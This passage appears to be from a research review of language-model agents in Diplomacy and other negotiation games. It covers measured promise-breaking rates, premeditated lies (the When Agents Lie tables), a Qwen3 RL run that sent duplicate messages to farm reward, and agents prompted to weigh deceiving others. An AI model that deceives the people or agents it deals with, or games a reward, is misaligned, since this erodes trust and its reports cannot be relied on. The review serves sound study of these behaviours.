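Duffy and colleagues find this worrying for systems in which AIs deal with one another, and Mistral-Small does look gullible. The experiment gives less evidence about how the persuaders understood the other players. The researchers chose the method of persuasion, so no model chose to lie on the expectation that a lie would work. They also counted the labels that powers gave Turkey instead of the orders they issued, and a power that had just upgraded Turkey to "neutral" might still have attacked it.

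In other replays that tested the prompt, Devstral-Small gave more successful orders when the researchers left out the record of earlier turns, because old orders tended to sway models. But old orders are also evidence of who is working with whom, and DipNet coordinated less well without them. A prompt tuned to produce valid orders may therefore remove some of the information a model needs to predict its neighbors' moves.

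### Broken promises and bungled ones

The contracts that DeepMind's negotiating agents broke had exact terms, so a program could detect every breach. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether models kept promises made in ordinary language. Four models each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the models' promises, and another compared them with the orders that followed. The table shows the share of promises broken.

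| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These rates are much higher than the 0.8% reported for Cicero's messages to people, but that figure was a share of all messages, most of which contained no promises.

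Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that models are starting to recognize which promises would restrict them most, and to break those. Another possible explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. France can keep a promise of neutrality without writing any particular order. To keep a promise of support, it has to write a legal order that exactly matches the other power's move. The standard prompt's list of possible orders leaves out support for other powers' units, so the model has to work out those orders itself. If France meant to help but got the order wrong, it would appear in this table as a betrayal. GPT-4o's repeated judgments also agreed only moderately (84% of the time, or a kappa of 0.5 after allowing for chance).

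In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, gave Devstral-Small's Italy an ultimatum to pull back, offering to discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps if it did. Italy complied fully, but France invaded anyway, and Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that moving to Rome "disrupts Italy's southern holdings". In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia. It handed over Constantinople, which it could have defended, and at the end agreed to disband its fleet in Syria and gave Russia some intelligence about Italy.

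Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 assesses its opponents. The prompt doesn't name the model behind each power, so Kimi-K2 would have had to judge them from their play and messages. But it was also advancing in one game and under threat in the other, which could explain why it behaved differently. A model that tends to give in to forceful demands would also have behaved the same way towards o3. Replaying the Turkish position with Devstral-Small sending o3's messages would help to separate these explanations.

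### Richelieu: social reasoning by questionnaire

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) builds far more intention modeling into the software around the language model. Every turn, the agent writes down which powers are friends or enemies and what sub-goal each seems to be pursuing, then chooses its own sub-goal. While negotiating, it answers a fixed list of questions, including whether the other player is lying, what that player really intends and whether it needs to deceive them.

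Unlike Cicero, Richelieu judges whether to believe a message. It compares the message with the sub-goal it had already inferred for the sender. If it has inferred that Germany wants Belgium and Germany promises to march east, the mismatch counts against the promise. It also considers similar episodes from memory and a running score of Germany's honesty.

Richelieu builds its memory through self-play, in which copies of it play one another. It stores positions, sub-goals and later assessments of how well the sub-goals worked. When a similar position comes up, it adds the relevant episodes to the prompt. The language model's weights never change, and the memory contains no human games.

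In full-press games with the seats split between Richelieu and Cicero, Richelieu won outright 6.7–6.8% of the time per seat and Cicero 6.0–6.1%. Including draws in which the agent had the most centers, Richelieu came first about 15% of the time and Cicero 13%. Richelieu was at least Cicero's equal in these games, which is impressive for an agent without human data. However, the opponents were all programs, whereas Cicero's anchor was trained to predict people.

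Guan and colleagues also added Richelieu's parts one at a time and tested three copies against four Ciceros.

| Parts included | Wins | Eliminated or beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Plus modeling of other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Plus sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Plus negotiation questions | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Plus memory | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Plus self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

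Writing down other players' relationships and intentions helped only slightly by itself. The largest gain came when the agent also had to set sub-goals, perhaps because an agent without a plan has little use for a forecast. The later parts all use the model of the other players, so the table doesn't show how much worse the full agent would play without it.

Unusually, Guan and colleagues measured how well their agents inferred other players' goals. Richelieu played all seven powers, so they could check each agent's guesses against the others' recorded sub-goals. With GPT-4, the guesses about relationships were right 85.7% of the time and those about sub-goals 74.7%. Llama 3 did almost as well. But every player was answering the same questions in the same framework, so an agent could often have guessed Germany's sub-goal by working out which sub-goal it would choose in Germany's place. DORA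 also predicted copies of itself well. Guan and colleagues don't report how accurate random guessing would be, and they didn't test how well the agents guessed human players' intentions.

### DipLLM: a planner's judgment, learned by a language model

*DipLLM* also tests a no-press agent built with Richelieu's kind of prompting, but omits it from the main comparison because it played so badly. The paper's proposed agent gets its skill from fine-tuning, which is further training of the language model's weights.

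DipNet plays the training games. A version of piKL, with DipNet as its anchor, then estimates how good each set of orders is. DipLLM chooses orders one unit at a time, and training makes each order more probable with a weight of

exp(Q),

where Q combines the expected score with how likely DipNet would be to give that order. The language model thus learns to imitate the results of a search without running one.

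In a pool of five agents, all playing without search, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, Cicero 20.8%, DORA 5.7% and DipNet 1.8%. DipLLM also won more than one seventh of its games against six Ciceros that did search, and took 10–20% as long per turn. All of these games were no-press. Its researchers estimate that DipLLM's training used 1.5% as much game data as Cicero's.

Pretraining alone gave the language model little skill at Diplomacy. Without fine-tuning, it averaged 0.2% against six DipNets when it chose all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them unit by unit. Fine-tuning raised the unit-by-unit figure to 29.4%. Pretraining did help the model learn quickly. After fine-tuning on 500 games, DipLLM was 6.7 percentage points ahead of a DipNet fine-tuned on the same games.

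DipLLM does not output predictions of other players' orders. piKL predicted their likely replies when it evaluated each order, and DipLLM learned only which orders did well. It may have come to represent those replies internally, or it may just have learned which moves suit which positions. The paper describes one win over Cicero's France as a feint, in which English armies tied down the defenders while fleets slipped past, but tying down defenders is good play whether or not it deceives anyone.

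### Training a model that talks

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, labeled messages for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. Language models used a different mix of tactics from people, and fine-tuning on human games brought them closer. Human players who used a given tactic more tended to gain more centers that year, and the link was strongest for discussing moves (a correlation of 0.24). This may be because more people want to talk to successful players.

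Reward can also directly shape what a model writes, which it did not do for Cicero. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* analyzes two training runs in which Qwen3-235B played full-press games in Duffy's harness. The model earned 1 point for each center it gained, lost 1 point for each center it lost, and earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement turns. One run improved, while the other stalled, apparently because its model never learned to use the command that ends a turn.

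In the successful run, the model began to ask more questions to gather intelligence and to correct itself more often mid-reasoning. It also began writing as Napoleon. It started sending duplicate messages, an easy way to collect the 0.02 reward, and then copied its diary entries too, which earned nothing. The researchers tested whether a change in secret planning, in which the model proposed pacts to powers it was about to attack, could help a judge tell early games from late ones. The effect wasn't statistically significant, so the run provides no good evidence that reward taught the model to deceive.

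They then put ten of the learned behaviors, including coalition building, into the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 playing France. Its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. The reported p-value of 0.006 fits 20 games per condition, but the paper describes ten. With ten games, the same averages and spreads give a p-value slightly above 0.05.

### Telling a planned lie from a changed mind

When a model in the harness breaks a promise, it could have been lying from the start or could have changed its plan later. The same uncertainty applies to Cicero's promise to England. The diary can't be used to tell the two apart, because the model records its intent after a round of messages, when it may already have sent the promise.

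Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, solve this by asking for the plan first. In each round of a game, a model privately states what it will do and what it will announce. It then makes a public announcement, reads the others' and chooses its action. Applied to a French promise to stay out of Munich, the method sorts behavior like this:

| Private plan | Announcement | Action | Verdict |
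|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | Stay out | Stays out | Honest |
| Attack | Stay out | Attacks | Planned lie |
| Stay out | Stay out | Attacks | Changed mind |
| Attack | Stay out | Stays out | Planned to lie, then kept its word |

The premeditation rate is the number of planned lies divided by the number of broken announcements. If France breaks its word 40 times and planned to do so 30 of those times, the rate is 75%. If Cicero made a sincere promise and then replanned, breaking it would count as a change of mind rather than a planned lie.

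The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six simple games with five players and ten rounds. None of the games was Diplomacy. In one, the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, though all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one.

Each model's honesty varied by game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3% in a game that rewards matching the least effort anyone makes. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games where models broke their word most often, they had usually planned to, with premeditation rates above 90%. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses, GPT-5.2 had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke.

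Planned lies weren't always selfish. Groups of Llamas in the Diner's Dilemma kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left them all better off than the GPT-5.2 groups. When a single Llama played with four Claudes, it tended to order the cheap dish after the Claudes announced they would, but the Claudes then ordered the expensive one. Llama averaged 0.02 points a round and the Claudes averaged 2.62. Llama behaved as if announcements were binding, which is a poor way to forecast players who don't treat them as commitments.

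The premeditation rates also depend on the prompts. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the model will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two might differ. The final prompt repeats the private plan, so a model that follows it may just be staying consistent with what it wrote earlier. Shi and colleagues point out that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the action. A language model's plan is additional text for it to read, whereas Cicero's plan determined its orders if nothing changed before the deadline.

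Duffy's harness would need only small changes to run this test on Diplomacy. It could prompt the model for France's planned orders before each message and again after each reply, since a reply from Germany can be a good reason to change plans. Researchers could replay the same turn a hundred times, hiding the earlier plan from the model in some runs and removing the question about keeping agreements in others. If planned lies became rare without that question, the prompt would explain much of the scheming in the diaries.
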